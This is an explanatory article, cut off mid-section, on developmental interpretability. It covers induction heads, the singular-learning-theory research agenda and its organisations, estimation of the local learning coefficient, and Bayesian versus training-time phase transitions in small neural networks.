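# Developmental interpretability: how structure forms in neural networks during training

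## What is developmental interpretability and where did it come from?

Developmental interpretability is the study of how the internal structure of a neural network forms, changes and sometimes disappears during training. It is a branch of interpretability, which aims to explain what computations a network performs and why it behaves as it does. Most interpretability researchers study a fully trained model, while developmental researchers measure copies of the network saved during training to find out when a structure appeared, what came before it and whether it lasted.

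In 2023, a small group of mathematicians and AI safety researchers gave the name "developmental interpretability" to a programme built on singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. Researchers were already studying how structure forms in neural networks during training, and much research of this kind is unrelated to SLT.

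### Weights, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights. It takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The score for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction scores close to 0, and a probability of 1 in 100 scores about 4.6. The loss is the average score over a body of text.

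Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss in small steps, by gradient descent. Write w for the full list of weights and L(w) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(w) gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. One step replaces w with

w − η∇L(w),

where η is a small positive number, so that every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of text, hence the usual name, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network ends up carrying out. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer those procedures.

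A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one point in training. It is a complete working network, so any measurement that can be made on the finished model can also be made on a checkpoint, and repeating it across a series of checkpoints gives a curve over training time. Some developers publish their checkpoints (the Pythia language models are the usual example), which lets outsiders study a training run they could not have paid for.

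### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position in the text. The vector starts as an encoding of the token itself, and each layer of the network adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. If h stands for the stream at the start of a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, the layer does this:

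h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Each part of the network only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the original encoding and all the parts' contributions. Researchers can therefore ask what a given part contributed.

The attention term is itself a sum over several attention heads, and these move information between positions. For position t, a head computes a query vector qₜ; for each position s up to and including t, it computes a key vector kₛ and a value vector. The attention weight that t gives to s is

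exp(qₜ·kₛ/√d) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ·kᵣ/√d),

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the positions available to t. The head then adds the weighted average of the values, after one more matrix multiplication, to the stream at t. Queries and keys thus settle where information comes from, and values settle what gets carried over. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) moves nothing between positions. It transforms the vector at each position separately, with two weight matrices and a simple nonlinear function between them, and Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with the recall of facts.

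A component is any subset of the weights, such as one head or one MLP layer, and a circuit is a set of components that together perform an identifiable computation. The basic way to test whether a component belongs to a circuit is ablation, in which the researcher removes the component's output, or replaces it with something uninformative, and measures how much the predictions worsen. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the converse test, activation patching. The researcher records a component's output on a text that the model completes correctly, such as a sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and inserts that output while the model processes a text about the Colosseum. If the model then outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component plays a causal role in the recall. Such a test can establish one causal route to an answer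 without ruling out others. Barez and colleagues stress this limitation for mechanistic work in general.

### How an induction circuit works

The circuit that matters most for this subject continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Take the five tokens A B C D A, where the letters stand for any tokens at all. A good guess for the sixth is B, because B followed A last time. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to produce that guess:

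1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head gives its attention, at every position, to the position just before, and copies the identity of that token into the stream. The vector at position 2 now contains two facts: the token here is B, and the token before it was A.
2. In a later layer, an induction head forms a query at position 5 from the current token, A. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, that is, from the record of which token preceded each position. The query for A matches the key at position 2, and most of the attention weight falls there.
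3. The value at position 2 contains the identity of B. The induction head adds this to the stream at position 5 in a form that raises the score of B as the next token.

If B does come next, the same steps at position 6 favour C, so the circuit can repeat whole passages. The circuit doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it also works on sequences that never occurred in the training data. It needs two layers because the induction head can only match on "the token before this one was A" if a head in an earlier layer has already written that fact into the residual stream.

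In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) turned this behaviour into a test that works on models of any size. They fed a model a random sequence of tokens twice and looked for heads that both attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the score of the token they attend to (copying). They used random tokens so that memorised phrases couldn't help the model.

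Olsson and colleagues turned to training because reading the mechanism off the weights had worked for two-layer models without MLPs but not for large models. They followed 34 transformers through training and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short window early in training, which shows up as a small bump in the loss curve. In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, meaning the use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured this as the difference between the loss on the 500th token of a text and the loss on the 50th. According to Kendiukhov's summary, the change happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and the difference grew from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 on the logarithmic scale described above.

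Olsson and colleagues had stronger evidence than the coincidence in timing, which is weak by itself. When they changed the architecture to shift when induction heads could form, the improvement in in-context learning shifted too. In small models, disabling the induction heads at test time removed much of this ability. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they rated the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning there as only moderately supported. Later researchers were drawn to induction heads because people understood the mechanism step by step and its formation visibly changed a curve that every developer already plots.

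### The 2023 agenda

The second inspiration was a study of superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions by assigning features to directions that are not quite perpendicular. The overlap causes interference, which does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Some of these networks also changed in sudden jumps during training. It is still a hypothesis that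 large language models use superposition, but the toy model is small enough to analyse exactly, which made it a good place to test a theory of the jumps.

In July 2023, after a first summit on SLT and AI alignment, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which used these two studies as motivating examples. They proposed studying how structure emerges "through phase transitions during training" and interpreting a network one transition at a time.

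Hoogland and colleagues argued that sudden changes do occur in training, citing the two motivating studies and work on how the game-playing system AlphaZero acquires chess concepts. Such changes should be easy to find, since in physics some measurable quantity typically grows without bound at a transition, and SLT offers candidates for the quantity to watch, chiefly the learning coefficient, a measure of a model's effective complexity. The changes may also recur from one network to the next, as transitions do across very different materials in physics. If most of the important structure forms in a limited number of these changes, a researcher can compare the network just before and just after each one, find the weights that changed, and explain the new structure in terms of what was already there. For the induction circuit, that would mean explaining only a handful of heads at the moment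 they start to work together. The result would be a history of how the finished model was built, which Hoogland and colleagues likened to a proof that records every step of its derivation.

All of this hangs on the "if", and they said so. Under the heading "Reasons it won't work" they listed four ways for the agenda to fail:

- Transitions could be too infrequent, with a few large structures such as induction heads forming suddenly and nearly everything else growing gradually.
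- They could be too frequent, happening all the time somewhere in the weights, so that nobody can pick out the ones that matter.
- They could be too large, each involving most of the network, which would put the researcher back where they started.
- They could be too isolated, leaving a pile of separately explained parts and no account of the whole.

In response to the third worry, they cited earlier findings that networks can learn well even when training is restricted to changing the weights within a very low-dimensional subspace. They had no such evidence on the first worry, only a working hypothesis that enough structure forms in transitions to make them a useful organising principle. They set aside six months to check the basic ideas.

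The agenda uses "phase transition" in two senses. It can mean a sudden jump in a curve measured over training, which is what Olsson and colleagues saw. In SLT, it means that the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over all possible weights given the data, shifts abruptly from one kind of solution to another as the amount of data grows. A training run is a single path through the space of weights and has no posterior. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged this gap and conjectured that most jumps seen in training are also transitions in the SLT sense, because the same loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the weights) shapes both. An S-shaped curve alone does not establish that. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who later reviewed the post favourably, wrote that the theory was missing a link between ideal Bayesian inference and SGD. Kosoy also doubted that transitions should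 be central, and thought it more important to explain why networks generalise to new data, whether or not transitions are involved.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

Members of the same group founded a research organisation, Timaeus, in October 2023 to pursue the agenda. It began with four people and $145,000, and by early 2025 it had eight people and around $2.5 million for the year. By then Timaeus had restated the underlying idea as a correspondence between four kinds of structure: patterns in the training data, the shape of the loss landscape, the path training takes, and the algorithms inside the finished network. The data and architecture determine the landscape, the landscape and optimiser determine the path, and the path determines which algorithms the network ends up with.

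The induction circuit is an example of how this would work. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so weights that implement match-and-copy have a lower loss than similar weights that don't. SGD eventually moves towards those weights, and the two heads appear. If these links hold in general, a researcher could infer something about the algorithms from the geometry of the landscape, or change the data to get a different algorithm. Each link is an empirical claim, and so far the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

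In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute had formed a nonprofit called Sequent. Its founding team included Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and three of the four people who wrote the 2023 agenda. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a formal verification startup was already using that name and that the new organisation would be called Resolution.

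Resolution has since received a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, with a base sum of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant is far larger than Timaeus's old budget, but it funds a range of approaches to aligning superintelligent AI, including game theory and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), so its size does not measure support for developmental interpretability. Resolution has a specific role for SLT in this work. Researchers might use it to find when in training an intervention has the most effect, while other research would have to settle what behaviour to aim for.

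### A narrow and a wide sense

The study of checkpoints predates Timaeus. A footnote in its founders' 2023 post credits Naomi Saphra, whose essay "Interpretability Creationism" had already proposed that any analysis run on a final model should also be run on several earlier checkpoints. This kind of work does not require SLT, and *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-authored, lists many examples. In 2019, Saphra and Adam Lopez found that language models learn syntax before semantics. Other groups have tracked circuits across checkpoints and model sizes, or split the loss by type of text and found abrupt gains in single skills even though the average loss fell smoothly.

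The term therefore has two meanings. In the narrow sense, it refers to the agenda Hoogland (2023) described in *Developmental Interpretability*, which is grounded in SLT and aimed at the sudden onset of capabilities, including dangerous ones. Kendiukhov uses it in the wide sense, for any study of how mechanisms form, evolve and stabilise during training. Barez and colleagues keep the narrow meaning and call most of the remaining work "Interpretability Across Time". They distinguish the two by purpose, using developmental interpretability for work meant to explain how structure forms and interpretability across time for work meant to forecast what a model will become and adjust its training along the way.

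That line fits the founding documents poorly, since Hoogland's description already included preventing unwanted capabilities as well as detecting them. The two camps differ more in method than in purpose, though their methods also overlap. Timaeus itself notes that researchers can study development without SLT, or apply SLT to a finished model without studying its development. The distinction matters most for weighing evidence. If most structure in large models turns out to grow gradually, the 2023 agenda would lose its organising principle, but tracking a circuit across checkpoints would be as informative as before.

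## What does the local learning coefficient measure?

The learning coefficient was the 2023 agenda's main candidate for a quantity to watch during training. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the version that applies to a particular setting of the weights, so researchers can estimate it at every checkpoint. It measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. The LLC is low where the loss landscape is degenerate, meaning that many small changes to the weights barely change the loss.

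Neural networks have a lot of this freedom. Many use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it does not change what the network computes. If a unit outputs zero for every input in the data, its outgoing weights can take any value. The number of weights therefore overstates how much training has constrained the network.

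### Volume near a minimum

Take a local minimum w* of the loss L, where L is the average over the whole data distribution and not just a finite sample. Draw a small ball around w*, pick a threshold ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is less than L(w*) + ε. Sumio Watanabe proved, under some technical conditions, that as ε shrinks this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

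where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. Watanabe stated the result for the whole space of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum and named λ the LLC.

When m is 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^−λ. Specifying a region that fills a fraction 2^−k of the ball takes k bits, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. Some small examples show how this works, each with a minimum loss of zero at the origin.

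- **u² + v².** The weights with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1.
- **(u + v)².** Only the sum matters. The allowed region is a strip along the line u + v = 0, with a width proportional to √ε and a length set by the ball, so λ = 1/2.
- **u⁴, with one variable.** The region is the interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Halving the threshold shortens the interval by only 16%.
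- **u²v².** The loss is zero along both axes. Inside the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1, the area is 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The dominant term is √ε log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The extra logarithm comes from the place where the two valleys cross.

The last case follows a general rule. For a product of even powers, such as u²v⁴, each variable with exponent 2k gives the value 1/(2k). The LLC is the smallest of these values, and m is the number of variables that attain it. Other functions first need a change of variables that turns them into such a product, and a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that one exists for the functions in Watanabe's theory. If the change of variables rescales volume by a factor u^h, the value for u becomes (h + 1)/(2k). For u² + v², setting v = us gives u²(1 + s²) and a volume factor of |u|. Here k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = 2/2 = 1, which agrees with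 the result for the disc.

Finding such a change of variables by hand soon becomes impossible. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) describes an algorithm that finishes for any polynomial in two variables, but a small language model has millions of variables.

### Why curvature is not enough

If the loss is quadratic in all d directions, the LLC is d/2. Each quadratic direction contributes 1/2, a separate quartic one contributes 1/4, and one that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. The LLC thus resembles half an effective parameter count in which weights with little effect on the loss count only partially.

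Older measures of flatness rely on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and its rank is the number of directions with nonzero curvature. The trace depends on steepness, which has no effect on λ: the loss au² + bv² has λ = 1 for any positive a and b. The rank doesn't depend on steepness, but it also doesn't distinguish between different kinds of flat direction. It is 1 both for u² + v⁴ and for u² with v unused, although λ is 3/4 for the first and 1/2 for the second. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a pair of losses that no Hessian measure can distinguish. Both u⁴ + v⁴ and u²v⁴ have a Hessian of zero at the origin, but λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

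Rescaling a ReLU unit as described above also changes the Hessian, even though the network computes the same function. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

The two kinds of measure also give different results in practice. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues in a small transformer trained on regression problems, and these revealed only one of the four stage boundaries found from the LLC curve. Because they used the LLC to define the boundaries, the comparison can't show which measure is better.

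A function with a low LLC can still be complex. Joar Skalse argued in a 2023 criticism of SLT that the LLC depends on how an architecture represents functions, so a preference for low LLCs cannot by itself explain why neural networks favour simple functions. Lau and colleagues agree, and illustrate the point with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function, at w = 1, has an LLC of 1/2, while the lookup table, at w = 0, has an LLC of only 1/16 because the loss is extremely flat there. Lau and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is less severe in real networks, whose weights behave more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, but they offer this as an intuition.

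### The posterior and the free energy

The LLC matters in SLT because it helps determine which weights a Bayesian learner believes in. Such a learner starts from a prior distribution φ(w) over the weights. After n data points it holds a posterior distribution proportional to

φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)),

where Lₙ is the average loss on those points. The share of the posterior that falls in a region is proportional to the integral of this expression over the region. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of that integral, so the region with the lowest free energy has the largest share.

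A rough argument connects F to volume. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n get an exponentially small factor and hardly count. The integral is therefore about exp(−nLₙ(w*)) times the volume of weights with excess loss below 1/n. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives n^−λ (log n)^(m−1), and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

F ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

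The remaining terms stay bounded as n grows. When m = 1, the formula reduces to nL + λ log n, a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The accuracy term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n, so complexity matters most when data are scarce.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that region A has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 10, and region B has a loss of 0.08 and an LLC of 40. B fits better but occupies far less volume. Their free energies are equal when 0.02n = 30 log n, at about n = 14,400. With 14,000 data points, A's free energy is lower by 6.4, so the posterior favours A by about 600 to 1. With 15,000, B's is lower by 11.5, so the posterior favours B by about 100,000 to 1. A 7% increase in data therefore moves nearly all the posterior probability from A to B. This is a phase transition in the Bayesian sense, and the calculation does not involve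 gradient descent.

### How to estimate it

No one can directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions. As the tutorial *learning coefficient estimation the details* explains, researchers instead construct a probability distribution in which λ determines an average, draw samples from it, and solve for λ. Lau and colleagues use a local posterior,

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

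which favours weights that have a low loss and lie close to the checkpoint w*. Their estimator is

λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)),

where E is the average over the local posterior. In words, they disturb the weights at random, see how much the loss rises on average, and rescale. In a degenerate landscape the disturbed weights easily find places where the loss is still low, so the estimate is small.

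The one-variable cases confirm that the rescaling is right, because it gives the same LLCs as the volume calculation. With t = nβ and the γ term left out, the average of tu² is exactly 1/2 when u has density proportional to exp(−tu²), and the average of tu⁴ is exactly 1/4 when u has density proportional to exp(−tu⁴).

To draw the samples, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary gradient descent with a pull back to the start and a deliberate dose of noise:

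1. Set w equal to the checkpoint w*.
2. Draw a random batch of data and record its loss L_b(w).
3. Replace w with w − (δ/2)[nβ∇L_b(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √δ z, where δ is the step size and z contains a fresh standard normal random number for each weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually between a few hundred and 50,000 times.
5. Throw away the early part of the chain (the burn-in), average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.
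6. Run several independent chains and check that they agree.

Updating only the weights of one component while freezing the rest gives a weight-refined LLC.

The inverse temperature β determines how strongly the sampler is biased toward low loss. It always appears multiplied by n, the number of data points, so changing β acts like changing the size of the dataset. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million data points. Hoogland and colleagues found this impractical because it requires tiny steps and very long chains. They replaced n with the batch size b and used nβ = b/log b, about 22 for their language model's batches of 100. The sampler then explores weights with a much higher loss than the theory assumes.

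The localization strength γ works like a spring attached to the checkpoint. If it is too weak, the chain can escape to a better minimum, and the estimate may turn negative. If it is too strong, the samples reflect the spring and not the landscape. A short calculation shows the effect in a quadratic direction with curvature a, meaning a loss of ½ax². The direction contributes

½ · nβa / (nβa + γ)

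to the estimate instead of the full 1/2. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 10, a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes only half its proper amount, and much flatter ones almost vanish. At realistic settings, then, λ̂ is a soft count of the directions that curve noticeably, which is close to the theoretical LLC only if few directions are nearly but not quite flat.

Lau and colleagues regard the step size as the most important setting. Steps that are too large make the calculation diverge, while steps that are too small keep the chain from spreading out fully, which makes the estimate too low. A short burn-in also lowers the estimate, because the loss is still climbing from its starting value, and even a slow climb can cause a serious underestimate. In their tests on networks with known answers, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain. The computing time adds up over a training run.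 Hoogland and colleagues needed around 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor to cover all the checkpoints of a language model with about 3 million weights.

### Tests against known answers

Deep linear networks are the largest models for which anyone knows the true learning coefficient. Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for it in 2024. These networks multiply the input by several matrices in turn, with no nonlinear functions in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but their loss landscape is very degenerate because one can insert any invertible matrix between two layers and cancel it with its inverse.

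Lau and colleagues generated between 54 and 100 random networks at each of six sizes, from about a thousand to 100 million weights, and their LLC estimates closely matched Aoyagi's formula. The estimates still matched when they used weights found by SGD instead of an exact minimum. However, the formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, so it is only a lower bound for the particular solution tested.

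Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, closed this gap by constructing solutions whose own LLC they could calculate exactly. They compared five samplers, again with up to 100 million weights. Every sampler could be accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two adaptive versions, which borrow from the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from one network to another. Given two networks, they also more often gave the higher estimate to the one with the higher true LLC.

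Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version because its failures are easy to notice. When its steps are too large, it returns absurd values or none at all, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong value. They saw the same pattern for single attention heads in a four-layer language model, where there are no true values to compare against. Newer work, including *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), has adopted this sampler.

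In the benchmark, plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at more typical ones. The two adaptive samplers overestimated the LLC at typical solutions, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain. They could test typical solutions only in networks of up to roughly 10,000 weights, because the exact calculation becomes infeasible beyond that. Deep linear networks also don't contain every kind of degeneracy, so good results on them may not carry over to transformers.

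*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports smaller tests of the same kind. In one, a linear network mapped 100 inputs to 100 outputs through a bottleneck of width r. Theory predicts an LLC of 100r − ½r² for this network. The curve fitted to the estimated LLCs had the right shape, but its coefficients were 13% to 14% too small.

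For polynomials of degree d, whose expected LLC is about d/2, the estimates were clearly too low. The inputs were limited to a short interval, and high powers of numbers below 1 are so close to zero that changing their coefficients barely affects the loss. SGLD treats these nearly flat directions as flat, which probably explains the low estimates. Lakkapragada's explanation is that the short interval makes different coefficients produce the same function, but two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. The largest polynomials also had about twice as many coefficients as data points, which makes the loss on the sample truly degenerate. Either way, the estimator seems to have measured a slightly different quantity from the one in the definition.

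### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition requires a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. The loss still slopes downwards there, and the sampler can follow the slope. On a straight slope with gradient g, the estimator returns −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is negative and unrelated to degeneracy. A larger γ shrinks this term, which helps explain why Hoogland and colleagues got stable curves throughout training once they localized strongly enough. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover this use. They suggest that the estimate may describe a different landscape, in which the current weights are at a critical point, but leave this as an open problem.

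The usual estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, which is a poor baseline if the checkpoint isn't a minimum. An alternative due to Toru Imai needs no baseline. It multiplies the variance of the loss across the sampled weights by (nβ)², which also tends to λ under suitable conditions. In practice, researchers compute each loss on a random batch, so the losses would vary even if the weights didn't change. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) evaluates the loss on several batches at the same weights to measure this noise, then subtracts it. For the loss u², where the target was about 0.55, the uncorrected estimate was 6.8 and the corrected one was 0.58.

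Cai then trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits. At epoch 40 (after 40 passes through the training data), batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value. Removing the noise reversed the trend between epochs 40 and 100. The uncorrected measure fell in all five runs, from about 801 to 559 on average, while the corrected measure rose in all five, from 180 to 228. The usual estimator was around −3,200 at epoch 1 and positive by epoch 40.

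The correction accounts only for noise in measuring the loss. A slope still biases the variance, this time by adding a positive term of the same size, and Cai doesn't present the result as a true LLC. The late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of run and localization strength, but it did not remain after an adjustment for linear effects.

### Unknown true values and sensitive settings

For transformers, there is no formula to check the estimates against, and no theorem guarantees that SGLD converges. The standard proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails even for deep linear networks, where the loss with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. They regard the accuracy of the estimates for these networks as an unexplained empirical fact.

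When the true LLC is unknown, compression provides the best available check on an estimate. In information theory, λ log n is roughly the code length needed to describe a good enough set of weights, so a model with a low LLC should still work when its weights are stored less precisely. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher estimated LLCs were generally harder to compress. When they stored each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This is evidence that the estimates track a real property of large transformers, though it cannot confirm the estimates' absolute size.

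Absolute values also change with the settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports estimates for a single trained model under different values of γ. The estimates varied log-linearly with γ, so they are difficult to compare exactly with theory and can be compared with each other only if the settings are the same. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes an alternative measure of local volume that has no spring and needs far fewer samples. It can use cost functions other than the loss, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), so researchers can study networks far from a minimum without an "ad-hoc localizing term".

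Defenders of the LLC mostly reply that relative values are what matter. Lau and colleagues used the same estimation settings throughout each set of experiments on an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images, even though most runs had reached the same training loss of zero. Hitchcock and Hoogland's results on order preservation also support this reply.

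Even with fixed settings, the adaptive samplers' bias depends on how degenerate the solution is, so a network that moves from a typical solution to a very degenerate one would show an exaggerated drop in the estimated LLC. In Cai's experiment, changing the baseline reversed the trend. From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the usual estimate rose from 253 to 373, but the estimate that used the lowest loss along the chain as its baseline fell from 117 to 91 on the same samples. A rise or fall in an LLC curve is therefore more convincing when it persists under a different sampler, localization strength and baseline, and when an independent measurement of the network changes at the same time.

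## Do networks in training follow Bayesian phase transitions?

On present evidence, they do so only in part. In small models, gradient descent pauses at the same solutions that dominate the Bayesian posterior, and it usually moves from simple ones to more complex ones, as the theory predicts. But it also misses some predicted transitions, and in one well-known case it moves the other way. The comparison is easy to muddle because researchers use "phase transition" for three different things:

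- An S-shaped curve, in which some measured quantity changes quickly after a long flat period. This can depend on the choice of measure. If a model's chance of predicting each token rises steadily from 50% to 95%, its chance of getting ten in a row right rises from 0.1% to 60%, mostly near the end.
- A Bayesian transition, the posterior's jump between regions of the weights as the number of data points n grows.
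- A dynamical transition, in which gradient descent stays near one critical point for a while and then moves quickly to another. A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. The steps become tiny near it, so the loss curve flattens into a plateau.

### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared Bayesian and dynamical transitions in a model small enough to analyse exactly. They used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with six features and two hidden dimensions. The network computes

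f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns and b contains six biases. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. Every input has a single nonzero feature, chosen at random, with a value between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error ‖x − f(x)‖².

If feature i has the value μ, output j is ReLU(μWⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ). This output should equal μ when j = i and zero otherwise. Four arrows at right angles achieve this exactly for four features but leave out the other two. With five or six arrows, neighbouring features interfere. Negative biases suppress the interference, and longer arrows make up for what the biases subtract. The best pentagon has arrows of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28, while the best hexagon has arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62.

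Chen and colleagues proved that these regular polygons are critical points and catalogued 18 families in all. Some differ only in the bias of a feature that has no arrow. That bias can be either 1/12, the feature's average value, or any negative number. In other families, large negative biases switch off one or more corners of a square.

| Solution | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth bias negative | 0.0687 | 7 |
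| Pentagon, sixth bias 1/12 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

For these solutions, the learning coefficient is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. The model has 18 weights, and rotating the whole figure doesn't change the loss, so the hexagon has 17 such directions. In the first pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary a little without changing the loss, which leaves 14.

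The posterior should therefore move from the first pentagon to the hexagon as n grows. Chen and colleagues put both into the free energy formula, with an added constant because the prior penalises longer arrows. The two free energies are equal when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75,

which gives n = 601. They then drew samples from the actual posterior, using ten datasets for each value of n, and sorted the samples by the number of corners and positive biases. The hexagon took over between n = 600 and n = 700. Without the constant, the formula would put the crossing near 445, so the loss and the learning coefficient alone don't settle the matter at this scale. Below n = 400 the sorting became unreliable.

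Chen and colleagues also trained the model by SGD on 1,000 data points. They started some runs near a square, so that they would pass through solutions with a high loss, and another 400 from posterior samples drawn at n = 100. The loss levelled off at values that matched the catalogued critical points. When it dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated LLC rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Many runs never made a transition. From one batch of 30, Chen and colleagues show seven that did.

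### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

From these results, Chen and colleagues proposed that every dynamical transition in training has a Bayesian antecedent, meaning that the posterior moves between the same two solutions at some value of n. The converse need not hold, because the posterior can move between regions too far apart for gradient descent to get from one to the other in practice. Under this hypothesis, the LLC should normally rise when the loss falls in a transition. If both fell, the new solution would have the lower free energy at every n (ignoring the constant terms), so the posterior would never switch to it from the old one.

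SGD made eight different transitions between catalogued solutions. The free energy calculation gives a likely antecedent for six of them. The other two are inconclusive because their predicted crossings occur at such small n that slight errors in the LLC or the constants could eliminate the crossings.

The pentagon-to-hexagon transition, the only one that sampling from the posterior clearly confirmed, never appeared in training. At n = 1,000 the posterior already favours the hexagon, yet no run moved to it from a pentagon. The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore weaker than the count of six out of eight suggests, also because those six antecedents were calculated from a formula, partly with estimated LLCs.

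### A general solution that gives way

The same trade-off might explain why some networks learn a general method and later lose it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied this in two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, 2025). Each training sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector of eight numbers and y is t·x plus noise. The vector t, called the task, stays the same throughout a sequence. To predict the next y, the model has to infer t from the earlier pairs. The tasks come from a fixed list of M vectors, drawn once from a normal distribution.

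Two methods work well here. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear rule, allows for any task from the normal distribution and so handles new tasks too. The specialised method takes a weighted average of the M listed tasks, giving task tₘ a weight proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)²/2σ²),

where the sum runs over the pairs seen so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. This method has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks but does worse on others.

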